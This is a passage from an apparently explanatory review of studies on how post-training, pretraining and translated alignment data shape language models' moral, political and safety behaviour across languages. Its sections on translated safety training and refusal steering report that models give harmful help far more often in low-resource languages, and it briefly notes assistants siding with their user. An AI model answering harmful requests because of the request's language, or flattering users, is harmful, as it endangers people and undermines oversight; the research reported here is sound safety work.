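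If a model settled its verdict entirely in English-like middle layers while reading the story, the language of the later reasoning should make little difference, but it makes a large difference for Ernie and DeepSeek. The experiment doesn't count against a weaker form of the internal-processing hypothesis, in which each language adds a constant to the model's state. Such a constant would change severity without changing priorities. Li and colleagues observed this pattern, but they didn't look inside the models, and the native-speaker instruction could also produce it.

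English alignment data could also explain why severity changes while priorities stay stable, if post-training taught a model when to condemn someone and this transferred only partly to reasoning in Chinese. The simplest version of this explanation has trouble with the direction of the change. The models were already more lenient than Reddit's users in English, and assistants tend to side with the person they are talking to. If English post-training taught them that habit and it transferred poorly, they should be harsher when reasoning in Chinese. Ernie's developer also probably used a lot of Chinese alignment data, so Ernie's shift may come from the content of that data rather than a shortage of it.

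The experiment limits how much fragmentation can explain for Chinese, because splitting the story into more tokens can contribute only to the input effect, where most flips cancel out. A language that tokenizers split much more finely, such as Hindi, could have a larger input effect.

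## Comparing models before and after post-training

Li and colleagues tested only finished assistants. Comparing each assistant with its base model can show whether a difference between languages existed before post-training. If only the assistant's answers differ between languages, post-training either created the difference or made an existing one visible.

If the gap between languages grows after post-training, it is hard to tell whether the model's leanings changed, because a base model may pick an option for its position in the list, regardless of its content. Suppose a base model leans towards "agree" in English and "disagree" in Czech, but follows that leaning in only 20% of prompts and otherwise picks whichever option comes first. If each option comes first half the time, the model agrees in 60% of the English prompts (20% plus half of the remaining 80%) and 40% of the Czech ones.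 If post-training removes only the habit of picking the first option, the model will agree in 100% of the English prompts and none of the Czech ones. The gap between the languages grows from 20 to 100 percentage points, although the leanings haven't changed.

### Value questions in eight European languages

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, asked whether a multilingual model behaves like one polyglot with a single set of views or like many single-language models with different views. They took their questions from the European Values Study, a large international survey, and avoided machine translation errors by using its human translations in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They matched 142 questions across the eight languages and used the 24 with a five-point answer scale, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

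They put each question to a model in every combination of the eight languages, the 120 possible orders of the five answers, two kinds of label (letters or numbers) and three ways of ending the prompt, for a total of 5,760 prompts per question. They took the label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

Labat and colleagues put ten of the questions to more than 30 open models and measured how often each model gave its most common answer to a question. A model guessing at random would do so about 20% of the time. Only seven models passed 40%, all of them post-trained. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, reached 63%, while its base model reached 28%. Moore and colleagues' opposite finding was clearest across different questions on one topic, not across formats of the same question.

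To see how much of the variation came from language, Labat and colleagues calculated the mutual information between the answer R and the language L:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L), where H(R) = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of prompts that get each answer, and H(R) measures in bits how unpredictable the answer is. H(R | L) is how unpredictable it remains, on average, once the language is known. In the invented example above, post-training would raise the mutual information from 0.03 bits to 1 bit. The same calculation works for the order of the answers. These are the results on the ten questions for the seven consistent models and their base models, in bits:

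| Model | Language, base | Language, post-trained | Order, base | Order, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.015 | 0.244 | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.324 | 0.654 | 0.261 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.048 | 0.235 | 0.677 | 0.222 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.071 | 0.378 | 0.428 | 0.241 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.081 | 0.193 | 0.525 | 0.230 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.127 | 0.286 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
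| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.244 | 0.466 | 0.303 | 0.253 |

In all seven pairs, language affects the answers more after post-training, and the order of the options affects them less. Post-training could be causing the language effect, or the base models' tendency to choose by position could be hiding it. The base models that depend most on order generally show the smallest language effect, which fits the second explanation. The base version of Qwen 2.5 7B depends least on order, and language affects its answers as much as it affects those of the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B, so at least one model's answers clearly depended on language before post-training.

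### The statements that divided the models

The seven consistent models also answered the other 14 questions. Language made a large difference to some answers and almost none to others. The table shows the mutual information, averaged over the seven models, for the statements where language mattered most and least. Labat and colleagues first merged the five possible answers into agree, neutral and disagree, so the highest possible value is 1.58 bits.

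| Statement (paraphrased) | Mutual information with language |
|---|---|
| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 0.56 |
| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 0.43 |
| Work should always come before spare time | 0.39 |
| Having children is a duty to society | 0.38 |
| Same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.15 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.14 |
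| Men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce | 0.12 |

Every model most often disagreed with the statement about men's right to jobs, in every language. The models agreed almost as uniformly with the statements about same-sex parents and pollution. They also answered consistently when asked whether other things matter more than the environment. Piper found similarly consistent answers when she asked whether a son's education should come before a daughter's.

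Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training explains the contrast. Developers train assistants to be harmless, and their guidelines typically cover discrimination and sometimes damage to the environment. They have less reason to cover whether work should come before leisure. Post-training may therefore have made the answers uniform on the subjects it covered and left differences on the others. This is plausible, but European writing on women's right to work may already be fairly uniform, in which case pretraining alone could produce the agreement. The base models' answers to individual questions could show which explanation is right if they were more reliable.

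The duty to care for a parent is close to the moral questions people bring to an assistant. But Labat and colleagues tested only one wording of each statement per language, and a translation can make a duty sound stronger or weaker. The survey also adapts some questions to the country. Its English version asks whether employers should favor British people over immigrants, so a different answer in Czech could come from the country in the question rather than the language. None of the four most divisive statements names a country.

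The experiment doesn't compare the models' answers with those of the people who took the survey, so it can't show whether a model's German answers resemble those of Germans, as the different-text hypothesis predicts, or whether they differ from its English answers for another reason.

### Taking sides between countries

Recording the probability of each option, instead of only the most likely option, can partly get around a model's tendency to choose by position. Bladon and Bent (2026) did this for disputes between countries in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They compared the base and post-trained versions of seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones.

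Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios involving two countries, A and B. In one, a military aircraft from A enters B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A says the aircraft entered because of a navigation error, and B says it entered deliberately. The model has to choose which country acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent replaced A and B with all 28 possible pairs from a set of eight countries, including China, France and the United States, and also swapped the two countries' roles.

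The score for China is the logarithm of the odds that the model sides with China. If the model favors China by c, and a tendency to choose the first option adds a, the score is c + a when China comes first and c − a when it comes second. Averaging the two scores gives c, which removes the effect of the order.

Bladon and Bent also asked which country acted less justifiably. A model that favors China should then choose the other country. If it doesn't, it is probably responding to something else in the prompt. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios that passed this check in at least 70% of model-language combinations.

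With English prompts, the base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, a 46% chance of siding with China, which is not significantly different from 50%. After post-training by Alibaba, its Chinese developer, it scored +2.91, or 95%. Its preference for China was much stronger against Japan and the United States than against Indonesia and Venezuela, and about as strong in politically sensitive disputes as in routine ones.

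The other models give weaker support to the claim in the paper's title. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it, the exception being 01.AI's Yi. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also counts the sizes of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but it includes GLM, whose supposed base model behaved so unlike the other six that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already been trained on instructions. Recalculating without GLM gives a p-value of about 0.07.

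For the Western models, "towards the home region" means only that they moved against China. Mistral 7B, from a French company, scored −1.46 for France with English prompts after post-training, so it tended to side against France.

The test might also miss a preference that a base model has. Mistral's base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is weak evidence of its preferences. The other six base models gave the letters a combined probability of at least 99%, but they may not have connected the letters to the countries well enough for the test to detect a preference. Bladon and Bent acknowledge this limitation and consider Qwen the best evidence that post-training can create a preference, since both of its versions answered in the right format.

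Even Qwen's preference for China was smaller when Bladon and Bent let the models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing. Qwen sided with China in only about half of its answers, because it tended to choose the second option whichever country that was. Its underlying score was still positive, at +0.84. The score for Google's Gemma moved further from zero, from −1.01 without an explanation to −4.65 with one.

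### Prompt language before and after post-training

If post-training makes a model's answers depend more on language, switching the prompt should have a larger effect on the assistant than on the base model. This is how much each model's score for China changed when Bladon and Bent switched from English to Chinese:

| Model | Developer's country | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
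| Mistral 7B | France | +0.60 | +2.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | United States | +0.06 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | +0.13 | +0.61 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | +0.22 | +0.88 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | +0.32 | −0.47 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | +0.13 | −0.99 |

Bladon and Bent tested whether post-training makes Chinese prompts push models further towards China, and found no significant effect (p = 0.66). But in that test, Qwen's large shift away from China partly cancels out other models' shifts towards it. The average size of the shift, regardless of direction, was 0.32 in the base models and 0.93 in the post-trained ones, and the shift grew in six of the seven families. With so few models, this is only weak evidence that post-training makes answers more dependent on language.

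The base models' shifts are small but all in the same direction. If the directions were random, they would all match about once in 64 tries. Chinese pretraining text that is more favorable to China would explain the pattern. So would the translations, since Bladon and Bent had a Claude model write the Chinese versions in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency.

Qwen's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese text is the main source of its preference for China. Its probability of siding with China was about 95% in English, 87% in Chinese and 71% in French. Bladon and Bent say its English score is too high for Chinese to raise further, but that doesn't explain why the score was lower in Chinese. Alibaba's training may have affected English answers more strongly than Chinese ones, or the English wording may have suited the test better.

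Mistral showed the clearest link between a language and a country. Its score for France rose from −1.46 in English to +0.45 in French, which means its chance of siding with France rose from 19% to 61%. However, the model gave the answer letters a combined probability of only 9% in English but about 60% in French, so the two scores aren't fully comparable.

Bladon and Bent also varied the languages of the scenario and the question separately. Mistral's score for China was −3.02 with both in English, −1.09 when only the question was in Chinese and −0.03 when only the scenario was. For Qwen, each change lowered the score by a similar amount. The models had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning whose language could have caused these shifts.

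Two other studies give pretraining and prompt language a larger role. Lerner and Yvon, in *Sur l’équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, had models translate speeches by politicians from different parties. Post-trained models tended to translate speeches better when the speeches were more predictable to their base models. Lerner and Yvon infer that political bias comes from pretraining and that post-training changes it little. But a model can translate a party's speeches badly because its training data included few like them, even if it isn't biased against the party's views. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, found that a model's answers on sensitive East Asian topics depended on both its training and the language of the question.

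### How far national preference stands in for moral judgment

Bladon and Bent's test asks which side acted more justifiably, which is a moral question, and its scenarios involve killing, coercion and blame. But they designed the test so that the facts would cancel out. Each country appears in both roles, so a model that judged only by conduct would score zero. Any other score would reflect partiality towards a named country. In the dispute over the paternity test, no party's nationality is given, and the verdict should depend on what the parents did.

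The test also can't detect a general change in severity like the one Li and colleagues found when models reasoned in Chinese. Because the model has to favor one of two countries, its score would stay the same if it became more lenient towards everyone. Developers may also have political or legal reasons to shape what their models say about their own country, and those reasons don't apply to family disputes. The Qwen results are therefore good evidence that post-training can change whom a model blames, but weak evidence that it causes language differences in everyday moral verdicts.

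### Example answers or preference pairs

Post-training has several stages, and Bladon and Bent couldn't tell which one changed the models. People who blame English alignment data are often thinking of preference training, where raters may pass on their own moral views. Bhatia and colleagues found that the earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, usually matters more.

The researchers trained base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families themselves and checked the models' stances repeatedly during training. The test had 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion. The models answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed. The change in the average probability of a stance measures how far training moved the model.

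One set of example answers, WildChat, comes from real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides. Training on it raised the probability that the smaller Llama model would take a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and most of the increase came in the first tenth of training. Another set, Alpaca, contains about 52,000 examples that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written ones. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral stance but raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.15.

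The models picked up the stances in their training examples. Among the examples relevant to the test, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was meant mainly to teach values, so a developer who fine-tunes a model on ordinary helpful answers in English may also teach it moral and political stances.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, which is similar to DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting point. They report little or no further change in stances, which is a fair summary for most subjects. But with UltraFeedback, PPO raised support on climate change by 0.20 and SimPO raised it by 0.27, both more than the 0.15 that they count as a real effect of Alpaca.

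The changes are probably small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. If both answers to a question about abortion are neutral, DPO trains the model to favor the better-written one, which does little to change the model's position.

To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they trained the smaller Llama model with DPO to prefer the supportive answers, its support for immigration rose by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO had almost no effect because it penalizes moving away from the starting model. When they trained the model to prefer the opposed answers instead, DPO moved it only part of the way towards opposition, which had been rare in its answers after fine-tuning.

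Preference data can therefore change a model's values if the answers in each pair differ in values and the training method allows a large enough change. For datasets like UltraFeedback, these results give little support to the claim that preference data in particular cause moral differences between languages. Preference data could still cause such differences in a commercial assistant whose developer deliberately contrasts moral positions in its private data.

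### Value changes in OLMo 3

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) gives an example of preference training that did change a model's values. It follows OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published the model at every stage of training, and uses 43,960 requests that each bring two values into conflict, out of 265 in total. A language model scored how strongly each reply favored either value, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. In their method, value i has a score sᵢ and wins against value j with probability

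P(i wins against j) = 1 / (1 + exp(sⱼ − sᵢ))

Two values with equal scores each win half the time, and a lead of 1 gives the higher value a 73% chance.

The ranking of values changed most during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and during DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. Fine-tuning on instructions moved values related to safety up the ranking, and DPO moved them back down. Bhatia and colleagues' finding about two public datasets therefore doesn't hold for preference training in general.

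However, part of this change may come from how often the model refuses requests. For many of the safety values, the reply that expresses them most strongly is a refusal, such as declining to help someone copy protected work. A model that refused less would score lower on all of these values at once, even if its moral views stayed the same. The researchers built a second test whose sample replies contain no refusals, but the values linked to refusal still tended to move together. We therefore can't tell from a drop in "safety" values whether the model would judge the parents in the paternity dispute more or less harshly.

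### Whether the changes carry over to other languages

Neither of these two studies reports a comparison between languages, and Bhatia and colleagues used only the English part of WildChat. They show that post-training can move a model's values, but not whether it moves them equally in English and Hindi. If training changes the probability of a stance by d in English, and a share t of that change carries over to Hindi, then

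gap after training = gap before training + d × (1 − t)

where each gap is the English probability minus the Hindi one. For example, take the 38-point rise in neutral answers on immigration. If half of it carried over to Hindi and the base model was equally neutral in both languages, the assistant would be 19 points more neutral in English. If all of it carried over, English-only training would create no gap. If the base model had been less neutral in English to begin with, the same training could even narrow the gap.

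Researchers could estimate t by asking a model the same questions in several languages after each stage of training. Bladon and Bent suggest doing this with OLMo to find out which part of post-training matters. The comparison would not show whether the language of the examples makes the difference. Testing that requires changing the language of the alignment data.

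## Adding alignment data in more languages

If models judge differently in Hindi because their alignment data are in English, aligning them in Hindi as well should close the gap. The cheapest way to get Hindi alignment data is to translate the English examples, and researchers have tried this several times. Most of these researchers measured whether models refuse harmful requests, not how models judge people's conduct.

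The refusal results are still relevant to moral verdicts, because both tasks require a model to notice something morally relevant in the text and act on it, and developers shape both behaviors in post-training. Refusal experiments can therefore show whether training in a language changes a model's behavior in that language, but not which verdict it will reach on a dilemma. The right response to a harmful request is the same in every language, so any difference between languages counts as a failure. If a model judges the parents' demand for a paternity test differently in Hindi, that could be a failure, or it could reflect what Hindi speakers think.

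### Translated safety training

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) first tested GPT-4. At most 2% of its relevant replies to harmful requests gave harmful help in high-resource languages, compared with 25% to 38% in low-resource languages.

To look for the cause, they trained the base version of Llama 2 7B themselves. They took HH-RLHF, an English set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and had a translation model put it into the other languages. The final mix covered five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). They first used supervised fine-tuning, then added reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the translated preferences. These are the percentages of relevant replies that were harmful:

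| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| After translated fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| After translated reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

The base model was almost equally unsafe in both groups, and the gap appeared only in post-training, as the English-alignment hypothesis predicts. But the gap also appeared when every language had the same training examples, so a lack of examples in a language can't be the whole explanation.

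These rates leave out irrelevant replies, which were the majority. Only 33% of the base model's replies were relevant in high-resource languages, and 25% in low-resource ones. As a share of all replies, refusals still rose less in low-resource languages after fine-tuning, from roughly 5% to 8%, compared with roughly 7% to 16% in high-resource languages.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining, because a model pretrained on little Hausa can't learn much from alignment examples in Hausa. Two other results support this conclusion. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't make the model safer, even in low-resource languages. The reward model also picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing. The weak reward model may also explain why reinforcement learning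 undid some of the progress from fine-tuning.

Their most direct check is less convincing. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than before in both the low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. If scarce pretraining text caused the gap, adding more should have narrowed it, unless the amount was too small.

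Bad translations could produce the same results. Each language had the same number of examples, but the Hausa ones were probably worse than the Spanish ones, because translation models also make more mistakes in Hausa. A reward model trained on garbled Hausa answers might do no better than chance, even if its base model handled Hausa well. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and listed limited pretraining data and a shortage of native-language preference data among the causes of weak safety. One project in their review found that 40,000 carefully filtered translations into Hindi worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. The quality of translated data can therefore matter, and Shen and colleagues didn't vary it.

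### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model that helps with a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it but not refused. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tries to distinguish these cases in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 23 languages grouped by their share of Common Crawl's web archive. The three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so they treated harmful and harmless requests differently.

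The researchers then looked for a representation of harmfulness inside the models, much as Xu and colleagues had looked for value concepts. They computed a harmfulness direction, v, by taking the average difference between a middle layer's states for harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages.

The harmfulness score of a new request with state h is h · v. Tests in other languages measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The rate would be 50% by chance, and it was above 85% in most languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests.

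Harmful requests in low-resource languages still had lower scores on average than those in high-resource languages. For example, a model might refuse any request that scores above 5. If harmful requests in English score around 8 and harmless ones around 2, the model nearly always responds correctly. If the scores in Yoruba are around 4 and 0, they separate the two kinds of request just as well, but the model answers most harmful requests because few score above 5.

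Aziz and colleagues used this finding to repair the models without retraining them:

1. They calculated a harmfulness direction for each high-resource language and kept the ten main directions that these have in common.
2. They fitted a simple classifier that labels a request as harmful or harmless from its position along those ten directions.
3. They recalibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
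4. When the classifier labels a request as harmful, the program adds the harmfulness direction v to the model's state in one middle layer, which makes a refusal more likely. It makes the opposite adjustment for requests labeled harmless, to avoid needless refusals.

The repair raised refusals of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. The difference between the two rates, which the researchers call selectivity, rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. Without the examples in the target language, the repair still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse.

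Even after the repair, the models refused far less often than they did in high-resource languages, and the reasons for the remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 94% of these failures were requests that the classifier had wrongly labeled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly labeled harmful, but adding the direction didn't produce a refusal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types.

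The paper's title overstates what the experiment shows. A classifier can find information in a model's state that the model barely uses. The harmful and harmless requests also weren't matched pairs, so the classifier's score may partly reflect their subject matter. Adding the direction did restore many refusals, which is good evidence that it affects the model's behavior. The researchers also make the more careful claim that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

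This doesn't necessarily contradict Shen and colleagues. The newer experiment tested models more recent than Llama 2 and none of the same low-resource languages. It also doesn't show which training stage is responsible. Too little Yoruba text could leave the model with a weaker signal of harm. Post-training mostly in English could also have taught the model to refuse only when that signal is as strong as it usually is in English.

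Moral verdicts could fail in the same way if presenting any story in Hindi lowers its score by a fixed amount, so that the parents' ultimatum crosses the threshold for condemnation only in English. Researchers could check this by finding the direction that separates condemned from excused stories in English and scoring Hindi stories along it.

### Training other languages to match English

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, found a way to get more out of translated data. They start from how strongly a model prefers a safe answer a to an unsafe answer b:

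preference gap = (1/|a|) log π(a|x) − (1/|b|) log π(b|x)

Here |a| and |b| are the lengths of the answers in tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Averaged per token, the safe answer was almost five times as likely as the unsafe one in English, but only about 5% more likely in Swahili. Fragmentation can shrink this measure because it spreads the same overall preference over more tokens. Fragmentation may partly account for the low figure for Bengali (0.04), but it's a poor explanation for Swahili's because Swahili uses the Latin alphabet.

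DPO trains the model on each translated pair separately. MPO instead trains the model until its preference gap on the translated pair matches its original gap on the English pair:

loss = (β × gap in the other language − original gap in English)² + penalty for changing the model's English states

The researchers translated only 100 preference pairs into six languages. These are the percentages of unsafe replies on one benchmark before and after training on the same data:

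| Llama 3.1 8B | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 14.6 | 20.3 | 16.8 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| After DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| After MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

DPO helped in every language except Swahili, where it made almost no difference. MPO cut the rate of unsafe replies in Swahili by more than two-thirds with the same translations and the same pretraining, so neither prevented this model from improving. DPO's result alone therefore doesn't show that a model can't learn to refuse in a language it barely knows. Some of MPO's improvement may be in comprehension, because Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant replies as unsafe. The gains were smaller for Gemma 2, whose average rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%.

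*Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses English preferences to guide other languages, but to improve general helpfulness. For a request in Swahili, for example, the method trains the model to rank the good Swahili answer first, followed by the good English one, the bad Swahili one and the bad English one. The preferences come from 3,000 English examples and their translations. A GPT-5 model then compared the trained model's replies with those of a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

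For Llama 3 8B, the win rate in Swahili was 61.8% with this ranking and 46.2% with fine-tuning and DPO. In Bengali the rates were 53.9% and 34.8%. Ordinary preference training on translated data made the replies worse in both languages. The ranking method didn't work for Llama 2 7B either, which won only 44.1% of comparisons in Swahili and 37.5% in Bengali. Both models had the same data and method, so something about the older model limited what it could learn. Its mostly English pretraining is a plausible reason, although the two models differ in other ways too.

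### Agreement on English terms

MPO works by making a model's preferences in other languages resemble its English ones. This is mostly harmless for refusals, and Zhao and colleagues justify it by treating safety rules as universal. They say they haven't tested the method on values that differ between cultures.

The same training could go wrong on moral questions. Suppose a model strongly prefers "the parents are in the wrong" in English and is undecided in Hindi, while most Hindi speakers side with the parents. Training on the translated English preference would make the model condemn the parents in both languages. The flip rate would fall, so a researcher who measured only consistency would report success, but agreement with native labels would also fall. Lee, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that biases in English source data can spread to other languages in this way.

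Training on English preferences can change a model's answers in other languages, even without translation. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used DPO on English party manifestos to move two multilingual assistants to the left or the right. They then tested the assistants on statements from European voting advice websites in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The assistants' opinions moved almost equally in all five languages. Before this training, the six models that answered most reliably had shown few differences between languages, and the researchers note that those differences didn't match the ones surveys find among people.

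This result counts against English-only alignment data as a cause of moral differences between major European languages, because training that carries over almost fully from English leaves little difference between them. The experiment provides no evidence about Hindi or Swahili, where less may carry over. Complete transfer would also be a problem on subjects where speakers of different languages disagree, because everyone would get the opinion in the English data.

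Collecting preferences from native speakers avoids this only if they have suitable answers to choose from. A rater who wants a reply that puts family duty first can't choose one if none is offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked people in five countries to choose between four replies in their own language. When models generated sets of replies in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets covered traditional values, and 30% covered values concerned with survival and security. Another sampling method raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

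Collecting preferences in English from people in many countries isn't a full substitute for collecting them in more languages either. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trained reward models on such English data and warns against assuming that they match preferences expressed in Spanish or Hebrew.

A fair test for moral verdicts would train three copies of one base model, one on English preferences, one on translations of those preferences, and one on preferences from native speakers of the other language. If the copy trained on translations had a lower flip rate than the English one, English-only data would be part of the cause of the flips. Comparing each copy's verdicts with native speakers' labels, on dilemmas where speakers of the two languages disagree, would then show whose moral views it had learned. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

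### Training on moral decisions in six languages

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) came closest to this by training three small assistants on moral decisions in English, Chinese, Spanish, Korean, Hindi and Malay. They adapted the test dilemmas to each culture instead of translating them word for word from English, for instance by replacing an American company with a Korean one, and had native speakers check the results. Each dilemma comes with a character whose values determine whether the correct answer is "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

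For the training, a larger model generated 500 new dilemmas per language, each with five characters. Each assistant worked through them and then trained on its own explanations that had reached the correct answer, with equal numbers from every language. It also got a new prompt, which had it pick relevant moral considerations from a list before reasoning. These are the average F1 scores, out of 100:

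| Model | English, Chinese, Spanish: before | After | Korean, Hindi, Malay: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 64.2 | 67.7 | 53.4 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.6 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 69.1 | 55.2 | 60.4 |

The second group of languages gained slightly more in all three models, but the gap between the groups narrowed by only about 1.0, 0.3 and 2.9 points. Most of the gap remained after balanced training on moral decisions in every language. A larger training set might have narrowed it further, and the generated dilemmas may have been worse in Malay than in English.

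The scores mostly measure how well a model works out what someone with given values would decide. They don't measure whether its own verdicts differ between languages, so they are more relevant to the hypothesis that models understand some languages poorly than to the one about English values. Lee, Kwon and colleagues also report that gains carried over between languages with similar structure, not between similar cultures. If training had mainly taught the models local norms, cultural similarity should have mattered more. Training also made Qwen3 4B reason in the user's language much more often, which could change its verdicts by itself.

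### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Post-training teaches a model individual answers, but it also gives the model a default character, the helpful assistant, which affects how cautious or accommodating it is on any subject. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) checked whether Qwen3 32B represents this character the same way in every language.

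They had the model answer 50 questions as itself, then again while playing 30 roles, such as a soldier or a shaman. For each of 31 languages, they subtracted the model's average state in the roles from its average state as itself to get an assistant direction. They then compared the directions across languages by cosine similarity.

The similarity between each language's assistant direction and the English one ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate measurements in English agreed at 0.97, and two in Swahili at 0.89, so measurement noise explains only a small part of the difference. Similarity averaged 0.85 for high-resource languages, 0.78 for medium-resource ones and 0.58 for low-resource ones. The assistant direction was also shorter in languages with less web text, which means the model's default character was less distinct from the roles it played. Gemma 2 27B and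 Llama 3.3 70B showed the same trends, though they were weaker in Llama.

Weak language skills may contribute to this pattern. The model fully adopted its role in 82% of replies in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones. The trends remained when Yoo and colleagues included all the replies, but a model might have a less distinct character in Swahili simply because it struggles with the language. The researchers also had another model translate the prompts, and no native speakers checked the translations.

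Chinese doesn't follow the trend. It has plenty of web text, and Qwen's developer is Chinese, yet the similarity to English was only 0.62. The Chinese assistant direction was also the longest of all 31, which means the assistant's character in Chinese is especially distinct from the model's other roles. A shortage of Chinese text or alignment data can't easily explain that. Yoo and colleagues suggest that training the model to follow rules on politically sensitive subjects in Chinese may have changed its character in that language. If so, the content of the Chinese alignment data mattered more than the amount. The same may be true of Ernie's leniency when it reasons in Chinese.

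A difference in character could affect moral verdicts. For example, an assistant trained to side with its user might do so less in Swahili, where its default character is less distinct. But the study didn't measure verdicts. Its correlations with the amount of web text also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, because languages with little web text usually have few alignment examples too. Measuring the assistant direction and the flip rate at several points during the post-training of an open model would show whether the two change together.
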